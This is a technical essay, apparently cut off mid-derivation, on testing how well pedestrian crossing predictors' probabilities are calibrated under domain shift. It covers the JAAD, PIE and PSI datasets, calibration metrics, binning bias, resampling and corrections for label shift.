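# Testing the uncertainty estimates of pedestrian behaviour predictors under domain shift

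## Crossing prediction, confidence and domain shift

Pedestrian crossing prediction means estimating from a vehicle's camera video whether a particular person is about to step into the road. An automated vehicle needs this estimate a second or two ahead so that its planner (the software that chooses speed and path) can slow gently for someone about to cross and drive on past someone who is only waiting for a bus. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio et al., 2025) cites World Health Organization figures of about 1.19 million road deaths a year, more than half of them among vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

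Most crossing predictors are neural networks that output a crossing probability between 0 and 1, which software then converts to a yes or no. Developers normally test a predictor in-domain, on footage held back from the dataset used to train it. But a vehicle sold to customers drives on different streets, with a different camera, among people with different habits. Domain shift is any such difference between the training data and the data encountered in use. Under domain shift, a predictor might still get most of its yes-or-no answers right while its probabilities become badly wrong, and a planner that weighs risks depends on those probabilities.

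### What the network predicts

Papers on crossing prediction from 2017 to 2020 defined the task so differently that nobody could properly compare their results. In *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction*, Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos reviewed fourteen models and found inputs ranging from a single frame to ten seconds of video. About half of the models sampled a person's whole path, including the part where the person is already in the road, which is easy to recognise and inflates the score.

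The benchmark by Kotseruba and colleagues fixed a common setting, which *TrajFusionNet* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025) still follows. The network receives 16 consecutive frames, about half a second of video, and predicts whether the pedestrian will start to cross 1 to 2 seconds after the last frame. The lower limit leaves time for an emergency manoeuvre. Kotseruba and colleagues judged street behaviour beyond the upper limit too unpredictable to be worth forecasting. The input can include the image around the pedestrian, the coordinates of their bounding box, the positions of 18 body joints and the vehicle's own speed.

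The way the benchmark selects samples matters when reading a predictor's output as a probability. The benchmark counts back 1 to 2 seconds from an "event", which is the moment a pedestrian starts to cross or, for one who doesn't cross, the last frame in which the camera can see them. "Not crossing" therefore means "did not cross while in view". A vehicle on the road cannot count back from an event that hasn't happened yet, so it has to run the predictor continuously. The share of moments that come 1 to 2 seconds before a crossing will usually be lower than the share of pedestrians who eventually cross, so moving from the benchmark to the road usually involves a small domain shift, even within the same city.

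Crossing also differs from intending to cross. *PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) treats intention as a state of mind that can only be inferred from behaviour, so it relies on the judgement of people who watched the clips. By that measure, 1,410 pedestrians in the dataset wanted to cross, but only 512 of them (36%) did so in front of the car. If a planner treated the output of a perfect intention model as a prediction of crossing in front of the car, it would be wrong about the other 898. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) later separated intention estimation, action prediction and event risk assessment. A paper's title may not show which of these tasks it addresses. *TrajFusionNet*, for example, has "crossing intention" in its title but predicts crossing. In what follows, a crossing predictor is a model that outputs the probability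 that a given pedestrian will start to cross within a stated time.

### JAAD, PIE and PSI

Most of the evidence comes from a few datasets, and the two most popular come from the same group at York University in Toronto.

JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) has 346 clips, each 5 to 10 seconds long. According to York University's *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset*, the clips come from more than 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe, in various weather. The paper that introduced the dataset, *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (2016), presents it as a way to show how much behaviour varies with weather, place, traffic and demographics. The benchmark has less of that variety because it excludes clips with night conditions, bad weather or low resolution, leaving 323. Researchers use two versions of JAAD. JAAD-behaviour contains only the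 pedestrians with behaviour labels, those who interact with the driver or need the driver's attention. JAAD-all adds everyone else in view, about 2,100 people who are mostly far from the road.

PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) is larger and more uniform. It contains over six hours of continuous footage from downtown Toronto, all filmed in daylight, in sunny or cloudy weather, with a 157-degree dashboard camera. Its labels cover 1,842 people close enough to the road to interact with the car, whether or not they want to cross.

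The recordings in PSI (Pedestrian Situated Intent) come from TASI, a road-safety research group that put recorders in 110 drivers' own cars around Indianapolis for a year between 2012 and 2013. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *PSI*, report that annotators picked over 3,000 potential conflicts from more than 70,000 encounters with pedestrians. In a potential conflict, the car and pedestrian would have collided if both had kept the speed and direction they had at some instant. The dataset is a random sample of 196 of these conflicts, each 15 seconds long. It has several editions, and Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, use one with 110 videos and another with 204.

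PSI also uses a different kind of label. For each frame, 9 to 24 licensed drivers judged whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car, choosing "Cross", "Not Cross" or "Not Sure". The label can change from frame to frame, and the annotators don't always agree. A predictor trained on these labels learns to estimate what annotators would think. That may be useful, but a 0.7 from such a model does not mean that 70% of similar pedestrians will cross, and it is not directly comparable with a 0.7 from a model trained on JAAD or PIE crossings.

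In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) trained predictors on one of these datasets and tested them on another. The crossing shares below come from that paper. The figures on occlusion (how often something hides part of the person) and height in the image come from Kotseruba and colleagues.

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Crossing | Share | Observations without occlusion | Height in the image |
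|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD-behaviour | 648 | 402 | 62% | 85% | spread fairly evenly |
| JAAD-all | 2,580 | 490 | 19% | 75% | many between 20 and 150 pixels |
| PIE | 1,842 | 512 | 28% | 82% | mostly 80 to 120 pixels |

Other papers give somewhat different counts. Kotseruba and colleagues report 495 crossing and 191 not crossing for JAAD-behaviour, and 1,322 non-crossers in PIE, where the table implies 1,330. The table also gives JAAD-all 88 more crossers than JAAD-behaviour, although JAAD-all should add only people who do not cross. The shares still show that the datasets differ enormously, but I wouldn't rely on the second digit.

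### From a score to a probability

The last layer of a crossing predictor produces a raw score, z, which can be any positive or negative number. In the model of Ashayer and colleagues, as in many others, a function called the sigmoid squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns a score of 0 into 0.5, a score of 2.2 into 0.9, and a score of −2.9 into roughly 0.05. Some networks instead produce one score per class and use the softmax function, which for two classes equals the sigmoid of the difference between the scores. Both functions give values between 0 and 1, so the output looks like a probability, but they don't ensure that pedestrians given an output of 0.05 cross in five cases out of a hundred.

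If anything ties a predictor's output to the actual frequency of crossing, it is training, because the usual training objective penalises probabilities that fit the outcomes badly. But crossers are a minority in PIE and JAAD-all, so both Kotseruba and colleagues and Gesnouin and colleagues gave the rarer class a larger weight in training, in inverse proportion to its share. This stops the network from predicting "not crossing" every time, but it also distorts the probabilities. PIE has about 2.6 non-crossers to every crosser, so a network that fitted the weighted objective exactly would multiply the true odds of crossing by 2.6, and a person with a real 5% chance of crossing would be given about 12%. Real networks don't fit the objective exactly, and developers can correct the output afterwards, but a predictor's probabilities still need checking even on data from the domain it was trained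 on.

The property to check is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Across all the cases where a well-calibrated predictor gives a 0.7 probability of crossing, about 70% of the pedestrians cross.

Two predictors can be equally accurate but differ in calibration. Suppose both pick out the same 100 people as about to cross, and 80 of them do. If the first predictor gave each person a probability of 0.80 and the second gave each 0.99, a planner relying on the second would expect one false alarm and get twenty. A predictor can also be well calibrated but useless. One that gave every pedestrian in PIE a probability of 0.28 would be almost perfectly calibrated on PIE, but it could not tell one person from another. A planner needs calibrated probabilities that also separate the people who cross from the people who don't.

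The benchmark reports only the second kind of quality, using accuracy, precision, recall, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and AUC, the probability that a random crossing case gets a higher score than a random non-crossing one. None of these measures whether pedestrians cross in about 70% of the cases where the predicted probability is 0.7. Gesnouin and colleagues found that predictors with equivalent AUC or F1 could differ drastically in calibration, and complained that their field was disregarding uncertainty altogether.

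In this literature, "confidence" usually means the probability a model assigns to its predicted class. With two classes, it is never below 0.5, so a crossing probability of 0.05 corresponds to a confidence of 0.95 in "will not cross". The crossing probability is the number that matters for planning, but the standard calibration measures often use confidence instead.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

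A crossing probability near 0.5 can arise for different reasons. If a pedestrian at the kerb is glancing between a phone and the traffic, half a second of video does not show whether they will cross. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more training footage would not reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data or knowledge. For example, a network trained only on daytime footage of Toronto has seen no badly lit streets at night, and adding footage of them would reduce this uncertainty.

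The sigmoid's single number does not separate the two. It may not even indicate a problem, because a network can output a confident score, such as 0.98 or 0.02, for a scene unlike anything in its training data. Some designs, including that of Ashayer and colleagues, therefore add a separate estimate of how far a case lies from the training data.

### What changes between one place and another

The table shows that the datasets differ in how large people appear in the image, how hidden they are, and how likely they are to cross. Kotseruba and colleagues found that performance on PIE dropped for people less than 80 pixels tall. The equipment also differs. PIE records the car's speed from a sensor, while JAAD has only descriptions such as "moving slow", so Gesnouin and colleagues had to leave speed out of their comparison.

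*Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of over 5,000 labelled pedestrians in dense Indian traffic, filmed by day and by night, often with no signal or crosswalk in sight. One of the two cameras records 25 frames per second, whereas JAAD and PIE have 30, so pedestrians in its footage would appear to walk a fifth faster to a network that measures time in frames. The benchmark's own model, PCPA, reached an AUC of 0.86 on PIE, 0.79 on JAAD and 0.71 on the Indian footage. The new dataset has its own training portion, so the lower score probably reflects harder street scenes rather than a failure to transfer from PIE's Toronto footage.

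Theorists sort such changes by what stays fixed. Call everything the network receives the input, and whether the person crosses the outcome.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of crossing given the full input does not. For example, more pedestrians carry umbrellas in a wet week. This is covariate shift if a pedestrian with an umbrella, at a given kerb and in a given posture, is as likely to cross as in the training city.

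Label shift is a change in the proportion of pedestrians who cross, while crossers and non-crossers each look the same as before. On a street outside a stadium, for example, one pedestrian in five might cross on a normal evening and three in five when a match ends.

The third possibility is that behaviour itself changes, so the same input leads to a different outcome. Bokkasam and colleagues describe two scenes in which a pedestrian steps out and hesitates. In the scene from PIE, the car yields and the pedestrian crosses, but in the one from their own footage, the car keeps going and the pedestrian doesn't cross. If a predictor learned from the first street that people who hesitate usually cross, its probability will be wrong on the second, even if the images are clear.

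The difference between two real datasets rarely fits a single definition of shift. Going from JAAD-behaviour to JAAD-all cuts the crossing share from 62% to 19%, as in label shift, but it also changes what the non-crossing class looks like, because the added non-crossers are mostly far from the road and walking along with the traffic. A move from Toronto to an Indian city plausibly involves all three changes at once, and an engineer can't tell from the test scores alone how much each contributed.

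The planner needs crossing probabilities that match how often people actually cross, even in a city that contributed nothing to the predictor's training data. If the predictor gives each of a thousand people at the kerbs of such a city a 5% chance of crossing, about fifty should step out. If two hundred do, the predicted probability is too low by a factor of four.

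## Measuring calibration, and checking the measurement

A pedestrian either crosses or doesn't, so a tester can't observe one person's probability of crossing and can only check calibration on groups. The tester groups pedestrians who received similar predicted probabilities, then compares the average prediction with the fraction who crossed. The result depends on how the tester forms the groups, how many pedestrians are in them, and whether the test uses the crossing probability or the predictor's confidence in its predicted outcome.

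### The four measures

Suppose a test contains n cases. For case i, the predictor gave a crossing probability pᵢ, and the outcome yᵢ is 1 if the pedestrian crossed and 0 if not. The tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and sorts the cases into them by pᵢ. Bin k then holds nₖ cases, with an average predicted probability p̄ₖ and a share ȳₖ who crossed. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

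ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any one bin:

MCE = maxₖ |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which scores language models' forecasts of real events, uses this form of ECE with ten bins. Gesnouin and colleagues bin the cases by confidence instead of crossing probability, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy, the share of yes-or-no answers that were right. Papers call both quantities ECE, but they can differ a lot on the same predictions.

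The other two measures need no bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A pedestrian given a 0.9 probability of crossing adds 0.01 to the sum of squared differences if they cross and 0.81 if they don't. Some papers, including *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), add up the squared differences for both classes, which doubles the score.

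Negative log-likelihood, also known as log loss, is

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. If a pedestrian crosses after the predictor gave a 0.05 probability of crossing, that case adds 0.90 to the Brier sum and 3.0 to the log loss. At a predicted probability of 0.001, the Brier contribution rises only to 1.00, but the log loss rises to 6.9, and at exactly zero it is infinite. Log loss is therefore better for detecting crossings that the predictor all but ruled out, although one mislabelled clip can dominate the result.

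Both scores are proper, meaning that a predictor gets the best expected score by outputting the true probability. ECE lacks this property, as an example below shows.

### A table worked by hand

The following test is invented. It has 200 pedestrians and five bins, and for simplicity everyone in a bin receives the same probability.

| Bin | Cases | Predicted | Crossed | Observed | Gap | Cases × gap |
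|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 100 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 7 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 40 | 0.30 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.8–1 | 20 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 15, and dividing by 200 gives an ECE of 0.075. The MCE is 0.20, from the top bin. The Brier score is 0.174 and the log loss is 0.551.

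The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first is the average squared gap, which is 0.008. The second, 0.166, is the average of ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ), the uncertainty that would remain after replacing each bin's probability with its observed frequency. Berta and colleagues give the general rule, from earlier work on forecasting, that any proper score is the sum of a calibration error and a remainder of this kind. Miscalibration makes up less than 5% of the Brier score here, so a tester who reported only that score would hardly notice that people in the lowest bin cross more than twice as often as predicted.

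### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the predictor is well calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal, apart from chance variation. A point above the diagonal means more people crossed than the predictor estimated.

In the table, the lowest bin gives a point at (0.05, 0.12), above the diagonal, and the highest gives one at (0.95, 0.75), below it. Both points show overconfidence, because the predictor was too sure that pedestrians in the lowest bin would wait and too sure that those in the highest would cross. The usual sign of overconfidence is a line through the points that is flatter than the diagonal. A steeper line is a sign of underconfidence.

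If the axes show confidence and accuracy, the left half of a two-class diagram is empty and overconfidence always appears below the diagonal. The reader cannot see whether the errors concern people who cross or people who wait. For a planner, this is the difference between braking unnecessarily and failing to brake. The diagram should also show the number of cases in each bin, because a point based on six pedestrians may be far from the diagonal by chance.

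### Where to put the edges

The bins in the table have equal widths, but half of the cases fall into the lowest one and each of the top three holds only 20. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025), a statistics paper unrelated to traffic, warns that equal-width bins can end up almost empty. Nearly empty bins affect MCE most. If a bin contains only one pedestrian, who was given a crossing probability of 0.6 and did not cross, the gap is 0.6 and probably determines the MCE.

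Adaptive binning sets the bin edges according to where the cases fall. The simplest kind is equal-mass binning. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) does this by sorting the cases by confidence and cutting the list into groups whose sizes differ by at most one. In the invented test, five such bins would hold 40 pedestrians each. The 100 people at the bottom would fill two and a half bins instead of one, and the 60 at the top would fill one and a half instead of three.

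Adaptive bins usually suit a crossing predictor, since most people on a pavement are not about to cross and finer resolution is most useful at low probabilities. But they can group quite different high probabilities together, and if a predictor's outputs cluster near 0 and 1, neighbouring bin edges nearly coincide and cause numerical problems. Gesnouin and colleagues chose adaptive bins for both ECE and MCE because both measures depend heavily on the choice of bins. For the same reason, their values are not comparable with equal-width values from another paper.

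### How a good ECE can mislead

A predictor that gives everyone the overall crossing rate is useless for telling who will cross, but its ECE is perfect. In the invented test, 63 of 200 people crossed, so this predictor would give everyone 0.315. Its ECE would be zero and its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. The predictor in the table has a worse ECE, at 0.075, but does better on both proper scores, with a Brier score of 0.174 against 0.216 and a log loss of 0.551 against 0.623.

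A predictor that has learned little, and therefore stays close to the overall crossing rate, tends to look well calibrated on data with that same rate. For example, one of the averaged models tested by Gesnouin and colleagues has an ECE of 0.02 on JAAD-behaviour but an AUC of only 0.58. ECE is therefore informative only alongside AUC or a proper score.

Another problem is that grouping cases by confidence can hide errors in the crossing probability. Suppose a predictor has a confidence of 0.95 in each of 100 cases. In 50 of them it answers "will cross", and all 50 people cross. In the other 50 it answers "will not cross", and 45 people stay on the kerb. In total, 95 of the 100 answers are right, which matches the confidence, so the ECE is zero. But the predictor gave the second group a crossing probability of 0.05, half the actual rate of 10%. The ECE misses this because the confidence is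 0.05 too low in the first group and 0.05 too high in the second, so the errors cancel. If the tester sorts the same cases by crossing probability, the two groups go into different bins, each with a gap of 0.05, and the ECE is 0.05.

The two versions agree on the table above, where both give 0.075, because the predictor is overconfident in both answers and nothing cancels. But nobody can know in advance whether they will agree, so a test meant for a planner should use the crossing probability.

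Opposite errors can cancel inside a bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) distinguishes the exact ECE, which compares prediction and frequency at every probability, from the binned estimate, which can hide opposite errors among neighbouring cases. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives an example of an artificial predictor that is wrong by 0.2 everywhere, alternating between too high and too low over 25 cycles across the range of predictions. The true squared error is 0.04, but with ten bins the binned value is at most 0.016.

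Real predictors are unlikely to zigzag like that. Errors are more likely to cancel between kinds of pedestrian. For example, a predictor might overestimate the probability of crossing for people near the car and underestimate it for small figures in the distance, with both groups in the same bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) covers several measures designed to counter cancellation, including one that partitions the cases. A crude version of this is to plot a separate reliability diagram for each group, and its only drawback is that each diagram has fewer samples.

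Finally, ECE is an average, and most of the cases in it may not matter. Suppose 950 out of 1,000 pedestrians are in bins with a gap of 0.01. The other 50 received a crossing probability of 0.05, but 10 of them (20%) crossed. The ECE is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.017. Most people would call that excellent, yet the predictor underestimates the crossing rate by a factor of four at the kind of low probability where a planner has to decide whether to brake.

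MCE would reveal the gap of 0.15 in this example, but it also measures absolute gaps, so it too can understate errors at low probabilities. An underestimate of 4 percentage points matters little at a predicted probability of 0.50, but at 0.01 it means that people cross five times as often as predicted. A tester can check for this by reporting the ratio of observed to predicted crossings in the lowest bins.

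Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, used real traffic data to predict whether highway drivers would change lanes within the next few seconds. One of their models had an ECE of 0.056 before any correction, which they considered relatively small. But in a reliability diagram with ten equal-mass bins, the points between 0.2 and 0.4 lay well above the diagonal, meaning that in that range drivers changed lanes much more often than the model predicted.

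### A check that needs only two published numbers

Readers seldom have a paper's predictions, but they can check whether its Brier score and ECE are compatible. If both are computed from the same predicted crossing probabilities, the Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the ECE.

To see why, call yᵢ − pᵢ the error of case i. The gap in a bin is the absolute value of the average error in that bin, which is how *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) writes it for confidence. Positive and negative errors can cancel in an average, so this gap is never larger than the average size of the errors. Weighting the bins by their sizes gives

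ECE ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ |yᵢ − pᵢ|

The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

ECE² ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)² = Brier

The inequality holds for any choice of bins, as long as the ECE uses the average prediction in each bin rather than the bin's midpoint. It also holds after averaging over several training runs, again by the second step. With two classes, it holds for ECE on confidence too, because an answer of "will not cross" turns p into 1 − p and y into 1 − y, which doesn't change the size of the error.

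Checking that the squared ECE does not exceed the Brier score is a weak test. A Brier score of 0.16 is compatible with any ECE up to 0.40, so passing proves very little. A failure means that something is wrong with the numbers or that they measure different things. The PSI 1.0 results of Ashayer and colleagues fail, with a Brier score of 0.093 and an ECE of 0.360, whose square is 0.130.

Such a pair could come from mistakenly comparing the crossing probability with accuracy. If a predictor gives each pedestrian in a group a 0.05 probability of crossing and 95% of them wait, it is perfectly calibrated for that group. But its prediction that they "will not cross" has an accuracy of 0.95, and subtracting 0.05 from that gives a gap of 0.90. The ECE formula printed in *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* makes this comparison.

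### Sampling error and overlapping clips

Observed frequencies are uncertain. If a bin holds n independent cases with a true crossing rate of q, the standard error of the observed share is √(q(1 − q)/n). For 50 cases at 50%, this is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated predictor could easily show a gap of 10 points in such a bin.

By this standard, the gap of 0.10 in the fourth bin of the invented table could easily be due to chance, because the standard error for 20 cases at 0.70 is also 0.10. The gap of 0.07 in the lowest bin is smaller but much better supported, because the standard error for 100 cases at 0.05 is about 0.02.

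Checking low predicted probabilities requires a large sample because the events are rare. Among 50 people with a true 5% chance of crossing, a tester would find no crossers about one time in thirteen and five or more about one time in ten, so an observed rate anywhere from 0% to 10% would be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point requires about 475 people. JAAD-behaviour has 648 pedestrians, and only some of them are in its test portion.

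These formulas assume independent cases, but the cases in crossing datasets are not independent. Gesnouin and colleagues cut their videos into 16-frame clips that overlap by 80%, so each clip starts about three frames after the previous one. The benchmark samples a one-second window before each event, which yields roughly ten clips of the same person. All ten show nearly the same movement and have the same outcome.

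Suppose the 50 cases in a bin are ten clips of each of five pedestrians. The bin then contains five independent outcomes, and the standard error at 50% is about 22 points instead of 7. In practice a person's clips may be spread over several bins, which reduces the effect, but the test always has fewer independent outcomes than clips. Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their highway data, where successive frames depend on each other, which violates the assumptions behind one of their calibration methods.

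A tester can get more accurate error bars by resampling pedestrians instead of clips. The tester draws pedestrians at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, keeps all the clips of each person drawn, recomputes the measure, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the endpoints of a 95% interval, and *Calibration without Ground Truth* uses the same percentiles in its resampling. When several people appear in the same video, they may be waiting for the same light or watching the same car, so it is safer to draw whole videos. To compare two predictors, the tester should compute the measure for both on every draw and look at the difference.

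Training a model several times does not show how much its results depend on which pedestrians are in the test set. Gesnouin and colleagues give a ± figure for the probabilistic models they trained five times, but they tested all five runs on the same pedestrians, so the figure reflects only the variation between training runs.

### The bias of binned ECE

Sampling error makes ECE noisier and also biases it upward. ECE uses the absolute value of each calibration gap, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling out, and even a perfectly calibrated predictor gets an ECE above zero.

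Chatterjee and Barber calculate this bias for the squared version of ECE, which averages the squares of the gaps. With K bins and n cases, the bias is at most K/n. For a perfectly calibrated predictor whose outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it is about K/(6n). Ten bins and 500 independent pedestrians give 0.0033, whose square root is about 0.06. With 5,000 pedestrians the root falls to about 0.02, so the same predictor would seem about three times worse calibrated on the smaller test.

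ECE tends to be overestimated more on smaller test sets, so when datasets have test sets of different sizes, a higher ECE on the smaller one may be partly an artefact. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) adds that the overestimate can also differ between models, so it may change their ranking even on the same test set.

Using fewer bins reduces the bias but makes errors more likely to cancel out, so a published ECE can be too high or too low. Chatterjee and Barber mention a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the number of cases, so a test with eight times as many cases would use twice as many bins.

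Another remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. For ordinary ECE, the method from *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* treats the observed frequency in each bin as the mean of a normal distribution with variance ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)/nₖ. It draws random values from this distribution, estimates how much they inflate the gap, and subtracts that amount. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with an integral, which is faster. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) found that, on synthetic data with a true error of zero, a corrected estimate of the squared error was closer to zero than the uncorrected one.

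*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* notes that the corrected ECE can be slightly negative on a small test set. The review still recommends it for deciding whether a predictor is calibrated, because using the uncorrected estimate leads to rejecting well-calibrated models too often. *T-Cal* (2022), which develops a formal test of calibration, found no clear relation between the corrected values and the test results for a set of image classifiers, so a low corrected ECE is not equivalent to passing such a test.

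### Alternatives to bins

No estimator of calibration error is accurate for every possible predictor, however large the test. Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof of this. The reason is that two pedestrians rarely receive exactly the same probability, so the data are consistent with a true crossing rate that jumps up and down between one output and the next. Every estimate therefore depends on the assumption that pedestrians with nearly equal predictions cross at nearly equal rates, which seems reasonable for a normal neural network.

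Their own measure, rankECE, makes direct use of this assumption. The tester sorts the cases by predicted probability, multiplies each case's error by the error of the next case in the list, and averages the products:

rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ (y₍ᵢ₎ − p₍ᵢ₎)(y₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − p₍ᵢ₊₁₎)

The subscripts in brackets give the position in the sorted list. If the predictor is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and their products average to zero. If pedestrians with similar predicted probabilities cross more often than predicted, by 0.1, their products average about 0.01, the square of the gap. The estimator requires no choice of bins, and its expected value never exceeds the true squared calibration error. In experiments with four models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, rankECE was substantially closer to the reference value than the binned estimates.

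Overlapping clips would inflate rankECE, however. Two clips of the same pedestrian get almost the same probability, so they sit next to each other in the list, and they share an outcome. Multiplying their errors then amounts to squaring one error, which always gives a positive number. If nearly all neighbours were clips of the same person, rankECE would approach the Brier score, even for a perfectly calibrated predictor. Testers using rankECE on JAAD or PIE should first pick one clip per pedestrian.

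Berta and colleagues instead estimate calibration error by measuring how much a correction would help. Their method, V-ECE, splits the test cases into five parts. It uses four parts to learn how to adjust the probabilities, measures on the fifth how much the adjustment improves a suitable score, and repeats this for each part. An imperfect adjustment captures only some of the possible improvement, so the estimate is, on average, a lower bound on the true error. The same procedure can separate overconfidence from underconfidence.

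Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators of calibration error. They took the outputs of 176 real two-class models and generated new outcomes from known probabilities, so they knew the true error. Most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same cases overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of trials, while variants of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. But ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the standard version of V-ECE in accuracy, and the estimators that reuse the same cases were better at ranking models by absolute error.

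The models in that comparison used tabular data rather than video, and many were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012. Their test sets had 915 to 10,177 cases. Within those limits, the result suggests that a crossing study can keep using equal-mass ECE if it uses the crossing probability and has enough pedestrians. If the study adds V-ECE, it must keep all of a pedestrian's clips in the same part of the data split. Otherwise the method learns its adjustment from the same people it is tested on, and the estimate may no longer be a lower bound.

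## Theory: what a change of domain does to a predicted probability

When a vehicle moves to a new city, its crossing predictor still gives the same output for the same clip, but its calibration can change. Calibration compares the predicted probabilities with how often people cross, which depends on who is on the street. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a language model grading other models' answers can likewise be calibrated for one distribution of cases and not for another. Much of their theory covers any model that gives a probability for a yes-or-no outcome, so it applies to crossing predictors too.

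### The same score on different streets

Suppose a predictor gives a score of 0.4 to a large group of pedestrians in its training city. Half are at marked crossings, where 60% go on to cross, and half are at unmarked places, where 20% do. Overall, 40% cross, so the score is calibrated.

In a second city, people behave in exactly the same way, but 90% of the pedestrians who get a score of 0.4 are at unmarked places. The share who cross is now

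0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.24

This is covariate shift, and it means a score of 0.4 corresponds to a 24% chance of crossing. In a third city where 90% of the group are at marked crossings, the same score would correspond to a 56% chance.

Accuracy would not reveal the problem, because here it improves while calibration gets worse. A score of 0.4 counts as a prediction of "will not cross", which is right for 60% of the group in the training city and 76% in the second city.

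The calibration error arises because the score does not depend on the road markings. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, calls covariate shift benign in principle, since a predictor that gave the true probability for the full input would need no change. Such a predictor would give 0.6 at marked crossings and 0.2 elsewhere, and would be calibrated in all three cities. Real predictors don't account for everything that affects pedestrians' behaviour, so a change in the mix of streets can make them miscalibrated even if nobody's behaviour changes.

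Replacing 0.4 with 0.24 in the second city would restore calibration, but the new number would still be far too low for the people at marked crossings. Tasche points out that adjusting a score gives the true probability for each case only if the score contains as much information about the outcome as the full input does.

### When only the share of crossers changes

Label shift has an exact correction, which is easiest to derive using odds, the probability of crossing divided by the probability of not crossing. Let p be the share of pedestrians who cross in the training population, and x the input. Bayes' rule gives

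P(cross | x) / P(not | x) = [P(x | cross) / P(x | not)] × [p / (1 − p)]

The first factor on the right describes how much more common this input is among crossers than among non-crossers. Under label shift it stays the same, because each class looks the same as before. Only the second factor changes, from p / (1 − p) to q / (1 − q), where q is the share who cross in the new population. Therefore

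new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

Tasche gives the same rule in terms of probabilities and credits it to Saerens and colleagues (2002).

After a match, the share of pedestrians who cross the street outside the stadium rises from one in five to three in five. The overall odds of crossing rise from 0.25 to 1.5, so the correction multiplies each pedestrian's predicted odds by 6. A pedestrian with a predicted probability of 0.10 has odds of 1/9, which become 6/9, a probability of 0.40. If the planner kept using the old output, it would underestimate this person's chance of crossing by a factor of four.

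Even the best possible predictor needs this correction, because its probabilities are right only for the old class shares. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows this in a simulation, where correcting for the new shares made the probabilities almost perfectly calibrated.

Label shift leaves AUC unchanged, because crossers look the same in both domains, and so do non-crossers. Tasche points out that a difference in AUC between the two domains therefore rules out label shift as the only change. The predictors tested by Gesnouin and colleagues generally had a lower AUC on a dataset they had not been trained on, so correcting for the share of crossers would not have been enough.

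### What class weights do to the output

Class weights affect a predictor's output in the same way as label shift. They are still common in new crossing predictors, including TrajFusionNet+ (the successor to TrajFusionNet by Landry and Akhloufi) and the one Li and Müller (2025) present in *ACIT*.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, derive the effect. Let a be the network's output and let β, between 0 and 1, be the weight on the rarer class, here the crossers. For one case with outcome y, the weighted log loss is

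−β y ln a − (1 − β)(1 − y) ln(1 − a)

If the true probability of crossing for some input is γ, the output that minimises the expected loss satisfies

a / (1 − a) = [β / (1 − β)] × [γ / (1 − γ)]

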